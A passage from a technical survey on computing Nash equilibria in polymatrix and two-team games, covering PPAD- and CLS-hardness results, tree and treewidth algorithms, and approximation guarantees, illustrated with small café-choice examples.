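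Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues found the first algorithm of this kind in 2023, for a team against a single adversary. The players' payoffs need not be sums of two-player games. In each round, the adversary plays a best response and each team member takes a small step that lowers the score. The algorithm then uses a linear program to look for a mixed strategy for the adversary that leaves the team members little to gain by deviating. This step matters because best responses are usually pure. Near (0, 0), for example, Cleo's best response is always one particular café, but the equilibrium requires her to toss a coin. The number of rounds grows like 1/ε⁴. They also showed that the problem is CLS-complete at high accuracy, and in 2025 several of the same researchers proved that this remains true for a team of two.

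Gradient descent finds some equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one. If Ana and Ben start close to (0, 0), they end up tossing coins, with a score of 0. They would do better by both going to North, which lowers the score to −1. Finding the team's best equilibrium is NP-hard.

*Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) extends the method to several independent adversaries. Each adversary's payoff may depend in any way on the whole team's actions and the adversary's own action, as long as expected payoffs are quick to compute. Maddila and colleagues prove that each adversary can compute a best response separately, and the team then takes exactly the same steps as it would against a single merged adversary who picks an action for each of them. This avoids computing with the merged adversary's actions, whose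 number grows exponentially with the number of adversaries. The number of rounds is again polynomial in the size of the original game and grows like 1/ε⁴. The method is slower than that of Hollender and colleagues, which grows like 1/ε², but it covers payoffs that don't split into pairs.

In the paper's worked example, two defenders and two attackers each choose one of two locations. Two defenders at a location catch an attacker there, and one defender halves the attacker's reward. At the equilibrium given in the paper, each defender goes to the first location with probability 4/5, the first attacker does the same, and the second attacker always goes to the second location. Linear programming would also solve this game. Each defender present lowers the reward by the same amount, so the payoffs split into zero-sum games between attackers and defenders. If a lone defender had no effect, the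 payoffs would not split this way, but the new algorithm would still work.

### Two against two

If the adversaries also interact with each other, the reformulation as a minimisation problem no longer works. Computing their joint best response now means maximising a quadratic function, which is NP-hard in general. If both teams follow their gradients instead, no single quantity is guaranteed to fall at every step. Kalogiannis and colleagues showed in 2023 that several natural learning methods fail to converge even with two players on each team.

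In June 2026 two groups independently proved that the problem is PPAD-complete (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*; Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*). The result holds for two players per team with many actions each, and for large teams whose members have two actions each. It holds even when 1/ε is polynomial in the size of the game, so an algorithm like those for independent adversaries cannot exist unless P = PPAD.

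| Two-team polymatrix game | High accuracy | Time polynomial in 1/ε? |
|---|---|---|
| No lines inside either team | Polynomial time | Yes |
| Lines inside one team only | CLS-complete | Yes |
| Lines inside both teams | PPAD-complete | No, unless P = PPAD |

The main obstacle in the proof is that, in a two-team game, a player who reads a number always pushes on it, a side effect that the three-team construction cancels. Both groups build on the method of guessing the size of the push and compensating for it, which Bernasconi and Castiglioni introduced in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026).

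The construction contains a hard problem that includes, as a special case, finding an approximate equilibrium of an arbitrary polymatrix game with two actions per player, which we call the inner game. One team controls a list x of strategies for all the players of the inner game, and the other team controls a second such list, y. Payoffs that the construction can switch on or off reward y for being a best response to x in the inner game. If x and y are nearly equal while these payoffs are on, x is an approximate equilibrium of the inner game and the problem is solved. Otherwise, x and y are some distance apart. When the payoffs are off, other terms in the score pull x and y together. The distance between the lists can therefore store a bit, with 1 for far apart and 0 for close.

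Logic gates read these distances and switch the payoffs of other pairs of lists on or off. The gates form a circuit with loops, and finding consistent values for such a circuit is also PPAD-complete. A gate that reads a distance adds a multiple Δ of the squared distance to the score. This would normally destroy the bit, because the team trying to lower the score (if Δ is positive) or raise it (if Δ is negative) gains by reducing the distance to zero.

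The construction therefore stores each bit in many copies of the two lists. Copy r adds its own multiple $M_r$ of the squared distance, and the values of $M_r$ are evenly spaced over a wide range. In some copies $M_r$ almost cancels Δ, and these copies behave as if no gate were reading them. In the rest, x and y stay fairly close. Anagnostides and colleagues show that, for an inner game with n players, the squared distances over all copies add up to at most 3n when the bit is 0. When the bit is 1, the sum is at least 3n + 1 unless some copy reveals a solution of the inner game. Every equilibrium of the team game therefore yields either a solution of the inner game or consistent values for the circuit.

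The gates multiply a player's probability by a squared distance, which creates products of three players' probabilities that a polymatrix game cannot express. Anagnostides and colleagues use an identity to write xyz as a combination of cubes of averages, such as $\left(\frac{x+y+z}{3}\right)^3$. For each cube $t^3$, an extra player chooses one line from a list of tangents to the curve. The curve lies above its tangents, so a player who wants the highest value picks a tangent that touches it close to t. That tangent's slope is close to 3t², so the other players have nearly the correct incentives, although the score contains only products of two players' probabilities. For cubes with a negative sign, the extra player belongs to the other team. Polynomially many tangents are enough because ε is not exponentially small.

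No exact version of this replacement is available. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that a quadratic score always has a stationary point with rational coordinates, while some cubic scores have only irrational stationary points.

The last step replaces all these players with representatives, as in the hardness proof for two-player games. Each team needs two representatives because a single one could not encode a game between two clients on the same team. Large payoffs for detecting differences keep the two representatives' strategies consistent, and hide-and-seek games against the other team make them choose each of their clients about equally often.

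The proofs also show that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard when one side minimises and the other maximises a quadratic polynomial, but they need many variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) shows that two variables are enough for CLS-hardness if the function may be more complicated than a quadratic. For teams with a fixed number of players, the complexity of the problem for constant ε is still open.

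## Do simple networks, few actions or sparse payoffs make the problem easy?

Simple networks and sparse payoffs do little to make exact equilibria easier to find, but they help a great deal with approximate ones. The simplest connected networks are trees, which have no cycles. Restricting the network to a tree is not enough, because two connected players already form a tree, and finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players with many actions. Unless the payoffs are special, as in strictly competitive games, we also have to limit the number of actions.

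### Passing tables up a tree

We can choose any player in a tree as its root. Every other player then has one parent, the neighbour on the way to the root, and its other neighbours, if any, are its children. Players without children are leaves. If each player's payoff depended only on its own action and its parent's, we could pick an action for the root and work outwards, giving each player a best response. But a parent's payoff usually depends on its children's actions too, so we can't settle any player's action before its neighbours' actions.

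*Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) avoids this by postponing the choice. Its algorithm starts at the leaves and computes a table for each player U and parent V. With two actions per player, a mixed strategy is a single probability. The table marks a pair of probabilities (v, u) as compatible if, with V's probability fixed at v, U and everyone below U have an equilibrium among themselves in which U's probability is u.

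For a leaf U with parent V, (v, u) is compatible if u is a best response to v. Suppose V has a parent W and children $U_1, \dots, U_k$. Then (w, v) is compatible if the children have probabilities $u_1, \dots, u_k$ such that every pair $(v, u_i)$ is compatible and v is a best response to w and all the $u_i$. We can treat the branches below V separately because they affect each other only through V. At the root, the algorithm picks any probability that is a best response to some compatible probabilities for its children. It then goes down the tree and sets every other player's probability.

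Suppose Ana wants to eat with Ben, and Cleo wants to avoid him. Ben gets 1 point for avoiding Ana and 2 points for eating with Cleo. Ana and Cleo don't care about each other, so the network is a path with Ben in the middle, and we take Cleo as the root. This time, let a, b and c be the probabilities of going to North. Ana's table allows a = 0 if b is below ½, a = 1 if b is above ½, and any a if b = ½. Ben expects (1 − a) + 2c at North and a + 2(1 − c) at South, so he is indifferent when c = (1 + 2a)/4. Together with Ana's table, this gives Ben's table:

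| Cleo's probability c | Compatible values of b |
|---|---|
| Below ¼ | 0 |
| ¼ | 0 to ½ |
| Between ¼ and ¾ | ½ |
| ¾ | ½ to 1 |
| Above ¾ | 1 |

Cleo can't go to South for certain, because Ben would follow her there and she would rather be at North. For the same reason, she can't go to North for certain. She therefore has to mix, which requires b = ½ and c from ¼ to ¾. If we choose c = 0.6, Ben's condition gives a = 0.7, and all three are in equilibrium.

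### Why the tables stay small on a path

A table covers a continuum of probabilities, so a computer has to store it as a collection of shapes. Kearns and colleagues proved that the compatible pairs always form finitely many rectangles, some of which are just lines or points, as in the example. But their bound on the number of rectangles is 3ⁿ for n players, which is about 206 trillion for 30 players.

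On a path, each player has at most one child, and the tables grow slowly. A player V who mixes must be indifferent between its two actions. In a polymatrix game, this gives a linear equation between the child's probability u and the parent's probability w, such as w = (1 + 2u)/4. If w affects which action V prefers, V's table is the child's table with the u-axis stretched, shifted and perhaps flipped, then cut off at 0 and 1. New points appear only along the edges v = 0 and v = 1, where V may strictly prefer one action.

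Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg (2006), in *Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited*, proved that the tables on a path have polynomial size, because each step adds at most two new coordinates at which a rectangle begins or ends. Their algorithm finds all equilibria on a path in quadratic time when each player has two actions, and handles cycles in polynomial time. The result covers graphical games, where payoffs need not be sums of pairwise payoffs.

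Because the tables describe every equilibrium, the same researchers could use them in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* to find an exact equilibrium whose total payoff is within ε of the best possible. The best equilibrium itself may be hard to write down. In one of their examples, a graphical game on a three-player path with integer payoffs, a player in the best equilibrium chooses an action with probability √5 − 2.

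With two children, V's indifference condition involves both $u_1$ and $u_2$. If ten separate values of $u_1$ and ten of $u_2$ are compatible with the same v, up to 100 values of w may be compatible with that v, and this number can keep multiplying further up the tree. Elkind and colleagues proved that any algorithm that passes such tables up the tree and a solution back down takes exponential time on some trees, even if every player has few neighbours.

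Littman, Kearns and Singh tried to avoid the growth in *An Efficient, Exact Algorithm for Solving Tree-Structured Graphical Games* by keeping only part of each table. For almost every w, their algorithm keeps a single value of v. As w increases, this value jumps at up to 2n breakpoints. At each breakpoint, the algorithm treats every value between the old v and the new one as compatible. But the construction doesn't ensure that the players below V have an equilibrium for those intermediate values. Elkind and colleagues showed that the output is not always a Nash equilibrium, and the natural fix makes the algorithm exponential again.

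### Trees and paths can be hard

Deligkas and colleagues showed in *Path Polymatrix Games Are PPAD-hard* that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete on trees with 20 actions per player and on paths with 400. A different method is therefore unlikely to find exact equilibria on trees quickly.

In the gadget games used in earlier hardness proofs, each player stores one number, so the network has the same loops as the circuit it simulates. Deligkas and colleagues instead arrange the circuit in levels and have one player store all the numbers on each level. These players are connected in a line, each followed by an intermediate player that makes the numbers on neighbouring levels consistent.

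The number of actions per player depends on how many numbers each level holds. The circuit must read the binary digits of a point in a square and run a program on them, which would normally require storing many digits at once. The construction packs these digits into one number, so that the bits 1, 0, 1 become ½ + ⅛ = 0.625. Each level therefore needs only eight numbers: two for the input point, two for the output point, one for the packed bits and three for intermediate results.

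The output still has to return to the input, but connecting the two ends of the row directly would create a cycle. Instead, each level has two more numbers that carry the output back one level at a time. The computation forms a loop, but it uses the same row of players in both directions, so the network has no cycle.

Ten numbers require ten pairs of actions, which accounts for the 20 actions. Each pair has a total probability of 0.1, and the probability of its first action stores a number between 0 and 0.1. To keep the pairs equally likely, each player in the row plays high-stakes hide-and-seek against their own extra player, who tries to guess which pair the player in the row will use. Adding these extra players makes the network a caterpillar, which is a path with one leaf attached to each player on it.

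To turn the caterpillar into a path, Deligkas and colleagues merge each player in the row with the leaf of the next player. The merged player chooses an action for both, so it has 20 × 20 = 400 actions. The two original players don't play each other, so their payoffs add up, and each half of the merged strategy must be a best response by itself. Merging a player with its own leaf would not work, because those two do play each other and a merged player can't play against itself.

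On paths, the problem is easy when each player has two actions and hard when each has 400, but the boundary between these cases is unknown. Deligkas and colleagues ask about trees with two actions per player and paths with more than two, and both questions still appear to be open. Even for two-action caterpillars, it is unclear whether the algorithm of Elkind and colleagues is fast.

### Approximate equilibria on trees

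If a small regret is acceptable, we can keep the tables small by rounding. Suppose each player has two actions and total payoffs between 0 and 1, and we allow only probabilities that are multiples of 0.005. Each player then has 201 possible strategies, and each table has 40,401 entries. Rounding every probability in an exact equilibrium to the nearest multiple changes it by at most 0.0025. This changes the payoff of each action by at most 0.0025, so the gap between a player's two actions changes by at most 0.005. Rounding a player's own probability lowers that player's payoff by at most another 0.0025. Every player's regret is therefore at most 0.0075, so an algorithm that searches the grid for regrets of up to 0.01 is sure to find a solution.

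Kearns and colleagues used such a grid, but their algorithm tries every combination of the children's probabilities. If a player has 100 children with 201 possible strategies each, there are 201¹⁰⁰ combinations. *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (Ortiz and Irfan, 2016) avoids this by rounding payoffs as well as probabilities. Because a player's payoff is a sum, the algorithm can process the neighbours one at a time and keep only a rounded running total for each of the player's actions. Many combinations lead to the same totals, and the algorithm stores only one combination for each set of totals.

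The result is an FPTAS for tree polymatrix games with a constant number of actions. Ortiz and Irfan illustrate the improvement with a star in which one central player is connected to k = 100 others. At ε = 0.1, the original grid algorithm has a time bound of roughly 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ steps. Ortiz's 2014 refinement reduces this to (k/ε)ᵏ, or 10³⁰⁰. The new bound is polynomial in k/ε, which equals 1,000 in this example.

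This is consistent with the hardness result for trees with 20 actions, which concerns exact equilibria. The number of actions must be constant because it appears in the exponent of the running time. If it grows logarithmically with the number of players, the method takes quasi-polynomial time. With no limit on the number of actions, trees include all two-player games, which have no FPTAS unless PPAD = P.

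Barman, Ligett and Piliouras (2015), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Tree Polymatrix Games*, allow any number of actions m. Their algorithm is randomised, and the average number of steps it needs to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium is at most m raised to a power of order

$$\frac{\log m \cdot \log(mn/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

For fixed ε, the running time is quasi-polynomial. If m is also constant, it is polynomial in n, but 1/ε remains in the exponent, so the algorithm is a PTAS but not an FPTAS. If each player has at most a constant number of neighbours, the exponent shrinks to $O((\log m + \log n)/\varepsilon^2)$.

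Instead of a grid, the algorithm uses strategies that draw uniformly from a short list of actions, possibly with repetitions. Every game has an ε-Nash equilibrium in such strategies if the lists have about

$$\frac{8\,(\ln m + \ln n - \ln \varepsilon + \ln 8)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

entries. For ten players with five actions each and ε = 0.1, this means lists of about 6,600 entries and some 80 trillion possible strategies per player. The algorithm is therefore mainly of theoretical interest.

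For a player with few children, Barman and colleagues try all combinations of the children's compatible strategies. For a player with many, they use a linear program that lets each child play a weighted average of compatible strategies. The algorithm draws one strategy for each child at random, using the weights as probabilities. If each child has only a small effect on the parent's payoff, the random errors mostly cancel, and the algorithm needs at most two such draws on average.

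The proof therefore has to limit how much a player can earn from any one neighbour. For a player with d neighbours, the limit is the larger of 1/d and $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{6d\log m})$. Ortiz and Irfan assume only that the range of payoffs in each table is at most a constant, so a player may depend much more on one neighbour than on the others.

### Networks that are almost trees

Treewidth measures how close a network is to a tree. It is roughly the group size needed to arrange the players in overlapping groups that form a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, a cycle has treewidth 2, and a square grid with k players on each side has treewidth k.

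Kearns and colleagues suggested merging players into groups and running the tree algorithm on the groups. The algorithm must also check that the members of a group respond well to each other. Its running time grows exponentially with group size. On the grid with steps of 0.005, a two-action player has 201 strategies, but a group of three has about 8.1 million combinations.

Ortiz and Irfan's method is also an FPTAS beyond trees, provided the number of actions and the hypertree width are both constant. Hypertree width is a measure related to treewidth for games whose payoffs may depend on groups of more than two players. In 2017 Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani gave another quasi-polynomial approximation scheme for polymatrix games of bounded treewidth.

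Finding an exact mixed equilibrium can be hard even on trees, so bounded treewidth does not make the problem easy. Elkind and colleagues also proved PPAD-completeness for two-action graphical games with constant pathwidth and at most three neighbours per player. Pathwidth is like treewidth, but the groups must form a path. On arbitrary networks, even finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-action polymatrix game is hard for some constant ε.

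Pure equilibria are easier because each player has only finitely many strategies. Let α be the number of actions per player, Δ the largest number of players who affect any one player's payoff, and t the treewidth. The standard table-passing algorithm takes time that grows like $\alpha^{(\Delta+1)t}$ to decide whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium. Δ appears in the exponent because checking one player's choice requires knowing the actions of all the players who affect that player's payoff.

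In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, Lampis and Lu (2026) reduce the exponent to $\lfloor 2\Delta/3 + 1\rfloor t$. With three actions, Δ = 3 and treewidth 2, this lowers the factor from 6,561 to 729. For networks of pathwidth p, they obtain the exponent $\lfloor \Delta/2 + 1\rfloor p$ and show that any further improvement would refute a conjecture about how hard logical satisfiability problems are.

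### Sparse payoffs

Another simplification is to fill a game's payoff tables almost entirely with zeros. A two-player game is k-sparse if each row and column of each player's table has at most k nonzero entries, and win-lose if all payoffs are 0 or 1. Researchers had long known that win-lose games in general and 10-sparse games with other payoffs are PPAD-hard, but 2-sparse win-lose games have polynomial-time algorithms.

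Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games*, proved that the problem becomes PPAD-hard once each row and column can contain three ones. The best earlier hardness result for win-lose games needed the number of ones to grow logarithmically with the number of actions.

The hardness holds when 1/ε is polynomial in the size of the game, but not for constant ε. If both players in a 3-sparse win-lose game have n actions and choose uniformly at random, no action can earn more than 3/n, so neither player's regret exceeds 3/n. With 1,000 actions each, uniform play is a 0.003-Nash equilibrium. More generally, games with constant sparsity have a PTAS.

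The proof begins with a bipartite polymatrix game with two actions per player and payoffs of 0, 1 or 2. Each player's payoff depends on at most two others, and each player affects the payoffs of at most two others. Every payoff table has nonzero entries only along one diagonal, so each action can earn a positive payoff against only one action of each neighbour. As in the earlier proof for two-player games, two representatives play on behalf of the original players, one for each side of the network. The original players' games contribute at most two nonzero entries to each row and column of the representatives' payoff tables, which leaves room for one more nonzero entry.

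The hide-and-seek game that made the representatives name all clients equally often would use two nonzero entries per row and negative payoffs. Batziou and colleagues replace it with a variant of matching pennies played through extra actions. If each side has n clients, each representative gets n + 2 of these actions. The variant adds only one nonzero entry to each row and column of the clients' actions, but it requires payoffs of 8. The last part of the proof reduces all payoffs to 0 or 1 in small steps while keeping the game 3-sparse.

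With payoffs of 0 and 1 in the polymatrix game, the best construction that Batziou and colleagues found lets a player collect up to three ones. The two-player game would then need four nonzero entries per row.

For polymatrix games, Liu and colleagues had already proved that win-lose games with constant sparsity are PPAD-hard, though they noted that their method would not extend to two players. Some win-lose games remain easy for other reasons. An algorithm by Addario-Berry and colleagues finds an equilibrium in polynomial time for two-player games where we can draw every action as a point and every win as an arrow without any arrows crossing. In that equilibrium, each player chooses uniformly from some set of actions.

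## How close to an equilibrium can a fast algorithm get?

On trees with few actions per player, a fast algorithm can make every player's regret as small as we like. On arbitrary networks, the best guarantee so far is a regret of about one half, with each player's total payoff scaled from 0 to 1. In 2014, Deligkas and colleagues published an algorithm that achieves this for any number of players and actions. Guaranteeing a regret below about 0.088 is PPAD-hard. If every player has only two actions, a newer algorithm guarantees a regret of 0.191.

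### Descending on the largest regret

Let $f_i(x)$ be player $i$'s regret when the players use strategies $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the largest of these regrets. The Nash equilibria are the points where $f$ is zero. We can't simply minimise $f$, because it contains products of two players' probabilities and may have many local minima. The algorithm instead starts anywhere and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers $f$ fastest.

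A direction is given by a second list of strategies, x′. If all players move a small fraction t of the way from x to x′, player i's regret becomes approximately $(1-t)f_i(x) + tD_i$, where

$$D_i = \max_k u_i(k, x'_{-i}) - u_i(x_i, x'_{-i}) - u_i(x'_i, x_{-i}) + u_i(x)$$

and k ranges over i's best responses to x. In a polymatrix game every term here is linear in x′, so a linear program can find the best direction:

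$$\min_{x',\,w} w \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i(k, x'_{-i}) - u_i(x_i, x'_{-i}) - u_i(x'_i, x_{-i}) + u_i(x) \le w.$$

There is one such constraint for each player i and each action k that is within δ of i's best. The nearly best actions matter because one of them may become the best after the step. If the optimal w is smaller than f(x), a short step towards x′ lowers the largest regret. (The original program has constraints only for the players whose regret is currently the largest. The bound on the number of steps uses the maximum over all players, so it is safer to include everyone.)

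In each step, the players move a fraction δ/(δ + 2) of the way, and the algorithm stops when the largest regret is at most 0.5 + δ. Deligkas and colleagues prove that this takes at most (1 + 2/δ)² steps. For δ = 0.1, the algorithm solves at most 441 linear programs.

### Why the descent reaches one half

The descent can't get stuck above one half because it can always make progress there by moving every player towards a best response. Suppose each player shifts a fraction $s$ of their probability to a best response against the current strategies. Let $b_i$ be the payoff of player $i$'s best response before the move, and $u_i$ player $i$'s actual payoff before the move.

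After the move, i's neighbours still play their old strategies with weight 1 − s. No payoff exceeds 1, so no action can now earn i more than $(1-s)b_i + s$. Player i's own payoff is at least $(1-s)^2u_i + s(1-s)b_i$, counting only what i earns against the neighbours' old strategies. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives

$$\text{new regret} \le (1-s)^2 f_i(x) + s.$$

For small s, the right-hand side is about $f_i(x) - s(2f_i(x) - 1)$, which is lower than the old regret $f_i(x)$ whenever $f_i(x)$ is above one half. At a stationary point, where no direction lowers f, the largest regret is therefore at most one half. The δ in the guarantee accounts for the use of nearly best actions and fixed-size steps.

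The number of players does not appear because each of i's games involves only one neighbour. If i's payoff depended on the joint choice of all n − 1 other players, the chance that none of them had switched would be $(1-s)^{n-1}$, and the same calculation would show progress only while the regret is above 1 − 1/n.

The inequality also gives a simpler algorithm. If s is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in successive steps, the players' strategies are the averages produced by fictitious play, in which everyone responds to the others' past behaviour. After k rounds, counting the starting point as the first, the largest regret is at most ½ + 1/(2k). This bound is 0.6 after five rounds and 0.51 after fifty.

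In the first café game, where Ana follows Ben, Ben mostly follows Cleo and Cleo avoids Ana, suppose everyone starts at North. Only Cleo wants to move. Over the first four rounds the largest regret is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, within the guaranteed bounds of 1, 3/4, 2/3 and 5/8. The linear program takes more computation per step, but it finds the best direction rather than just one that works, so we can also keep running it after the largest regret falls below one half.

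The guarantee extends to two-player Bayesian games, in which each player has private information, called a type. If a bidder has m possible types and her rival has n, Deligkas and colleagues turn every type into a separate player and connect each of the bidder's types to each of the rival's. They multiply each type's payoffs against an opposing type by the probability of meeting that opponent, given its own type. The result is a polymatrix game with m + n players, where each player's regret equals that of the corresponding type.

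### Better constants for two players, worse ones for many

With two players, an algorithm can improve on the point where the descent stops. Tsaknakis and Spirakis, whose two-player method Deligkas and colleagues adapted, get a second strategy for each player from the dual of the linear program. Mixing these with the stationary strategies guarantees a regret of at most 0.3393. This was the best guarantee from 2008 until 2022, when *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis) reached 1/3 + δ by mixing in further strategies.

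In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li) lowered the guarantee to about 0.3095 + δ, with an algorithm and proof developed by OpenAI's Codex. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) cites a slightly better guarantee of 0.3092. For symmetric two-player games, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives 1 − 1/√2 + δ, or about 0.293.

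Nobody has found a similar repair for polymatrix games with many players. Deligkas and colleagues note that an obvious approach would require checking exponentially many combinations of strategies. Nobody appears to have improved on 0.5 since 2014, and Deng, Li and colleagues still quoted that figure in October 2026, in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*.

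General games get harder to approximate with each extra player. The standard method adds players one at a time. Suppose we can find an α-Nash equilibrium for r players. To add another player, we fix one of her actions, s, find an α-Nash equilibrium among the others, and compute her best response to it. She then plays s with probability θ = 1/(2 − α) and the best response otherwise. Her regret is at most θ, because she has regret only when she plays s. The others have regret at most α when she plays s and at most 1 when she doesn't, so their expected regret is at most θα + (1 − θ) = θ.

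This method gives 1/2 for two players, 2/3 for three and 1 − 1/n for n if it starts from a single player with no regret. If it starts from 0.3393 for two players, it gives the older records of 0.6022 for three and 0.7153 for four. Li, Li and Deng have since found a direct algorithm for three players that guarantees 0.5 + δ, and extending it gives about 0.667 for four players and 0.889 for ten. For large n, Tang and colleagues improve the guarantee to about 1 − 1.587/n, which still approaches 1. Polymatrix games therefore have the better guarantee when there are four or more players.

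This difference is probably unavoidable. Assuming the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, Deng and colleagues proved that for any constant below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an approximate equilibrium with that constant in general games takes more than polynomial time. This holds even when the input lists every payoff.

### Hardness at a constant accuracy

An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in quasi-polynomial time for any fixed ε. If this problem were PPAD-hard, all of PPAD would have quasi-polynomial algorithms, which few researchers expect. No such algorithm is known for polymatrix games with many players, and Rubinstein proved that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard for some constant ε. His proof does not give the value of this constant, which is very small.

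Explicit constants came from Pure-Circuit, a problem that Deligkas and colleagues introduced in 2022. It replaces the numbers in the earlier gadget circuits with three values: 0, 1 and ⊥, which stands for "neither". The task is to assign a value to every node of a circuit, possibly with loops, so that all its gates are satisfied. There are three kinds of gate:

- NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If the input is ⊥, the output can be anything.
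- OR outputs 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0. Otherwise the output can be anything.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or 1 to both outputs. If the input is ⊥, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

Without ⊥, some circuits, such as a ring of three NOT gates, would have no solution. Without PURIFY, we could satisfy every gate by setting all nodes to ⊥. With both, a solution always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

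We can build these gates from players with two actions, using one player per node. A player who always plays action 0 stores a 0, one who always plays action 1 stores a 1, and one who mixes stores ⊥. The following payoff differences are enough:

| Player | Gain from playing action 1 instead of 0 |
|---|---|
| Output of NOT | $1 - 2x_u$ |
| Output of OR | $(2x_u + 2x_v - 1)/3$ |
| First output of PURIFY | $(4x_u - 3)/3$ |
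| Second output of PURIFY | $(4x_u - 1)/3$ |

In an ε-well-supported equilibrium with ε below 1/3, a player whose two actions have payoffs that differ by at least 1/3 must play the better one. All four rows then give the right output when the inputs are 0 or 1. For PURIFY with a mixed input, the first output must be 0 if $x_u$ is at most ½, and the second must be 1 if $x_u$ is at least ½, so at least one output is always 0 or 1.

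Deligkas and colleagues prove that finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/3, even on bipartite networks in which each player has at most three neighbours.

### What two actions make possible

For well-supported equilibria, 1/3 is also achievable. We find an undecided player who has an action within 1/3 of the best whatever the other undecided players do, fix that action, and repeat. When no such player remains, each undecided player tosses a coin to choose an action.

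The fixed players meet the condition by construction. For an undecided player, the gain from action 1 can fall below −1/3 and rise above 1/3, depending on what the other undecided players do. This gain is linear in their probabilities, so when they each play both actions with probability 1/2, it lies halfway between its lowest and highest values. The lowest is below −1/3 and the highest is at most 1, so the midpoint is below 1/3. By symmetry it is also above −1/3, so the player can use either action and still meet the condition.

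If we only want small regret, we can use a stricter threshold p for fixing actions. Fixed players then have regret at most p. An undecided player's two actions differ in payoff by less than (1 − p)/2, so choosing between them by a coin toss gives regret below (1 − p)/4. The two bounds are equal at p = 1/5, so every player has regret at most 1/5, which was the best guarantee until October 2026.

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos then lowered it to 0.191 by making the decided players hedge. A player whose action 1 is best whatever the undecided players do now plays it with probability 1 − p instead of always. This costs at most p. In return, everyone's probabilities stay between p and 1 − p, which limits how much the undecided players can affect one another. An undecided player's regret is then at most

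$$\frac{1-2p}{4(1-p)},$$

which equals p at p = (3 − √5)/4, or just under 0.191. Every player ends up choosing action 1 with probability 0.191, 0.5 or 0.809. The result carries over to two-player Bayesian games with two actions per type.

The hardness result is weaker for ordinary ε-Nash equilibria because players can sometimes choose a bad action. If one action is better by g, a player can still choose the other with probability up to ε/g. With g = 1/3 and ε = 0.05, this probability can reach 0.15, so the stored bits are noisy and the gates have to tolerate errors. Deligkas and colleagues proved hardness for every ε below 2√73 − 17, or about 0.088, again with two actions and at most three neighbours per player.

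Two papers from late 2026 state this result with smaller values of ε. Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi (2026), in *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition*, use ε = 1/20, and Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, use every ε below 1/12. Both are below 0.088, so they follow from the same theorem and are not new thresholds.

| Polymatrix games | Fast algorithm | PPAD-hard | Unknown |
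|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of actions, ε-Nash | ε above 0.5 | ε below 0.088 | 0.088 to 0.5 |
| Two actions, ε-Nash | ε from 0.191 | ε below 0.088 | 0.088 to 0.191 |
| Two actions, well-supported | ε from 1/3 | ε below 1/3 | None |

The hardness result in the first row comes from games with two actions per player. A proof that used games with more actions might show hardness for a larger ε. A better algorithm would have to work for games with any number of actions.

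### Letting some players do badly

Another way to relax the problem is to ignore the regret of some players. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos consider games with a constant number of actions where at most two other players affect each player's payoff. Their algorithm finds strategies that are exact best responses for at least 3/4 of the players, minus a fraction that shrinks as the game grows.

The algorithm sets aside about a quarter of the players and gives them arbitrary actions. It picks these players so that the rest fall into small groups, with no loops of influence between groups. It can then solve the groups one after another, trying all combinations of supports within each. The fraction shrinks very slowly as the number of players grows, so the guarantee covers only 35% of the players in a game with 1,000 and 55% in a game with a million.

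### From polymatrix games to competing firms

In November 2026 Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi used the constant-ε result to show that a version of network Cournot competition is hard to solve. In network Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to sell in each of several markets, and the price in a market falls as total supply rises. In their version, price is a polynomial in total supply that falls more steeply as supply grows, and each firm's costs are a convex quadratic function of the amounts it sells in the markets.

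The difficulty of finding an equilibrium depends on the degree of the price polynomial and the number of firms per market. A fast algorithm finds very accurate equilibria for cubic prices with any number of firms, for degree four with up to three firms per market, and for degree five with up to two. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even at a constant accuracy, for degree four with four firms per market, degree five with three, and degree six with two.

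The proof turns each player of a two-action polymatrix game into a firm. Firms that share a market affect each other, but in the game one player must be able to influence another with little effect in return. Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi therefore connect the two players' firms through a chain of other firms. In each market along the chain, a change in supply affects a large seller more than a small one, so the influence grows in one direction and fades in the other. The chain has a fixed length because the original game is hard to solve at a fixed accuracy, 1/20. The proof that the firms' problem is also hard at a constant accuracy depends on this.

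## Which other multi-player games, and which weaker equilibria, are tractable?

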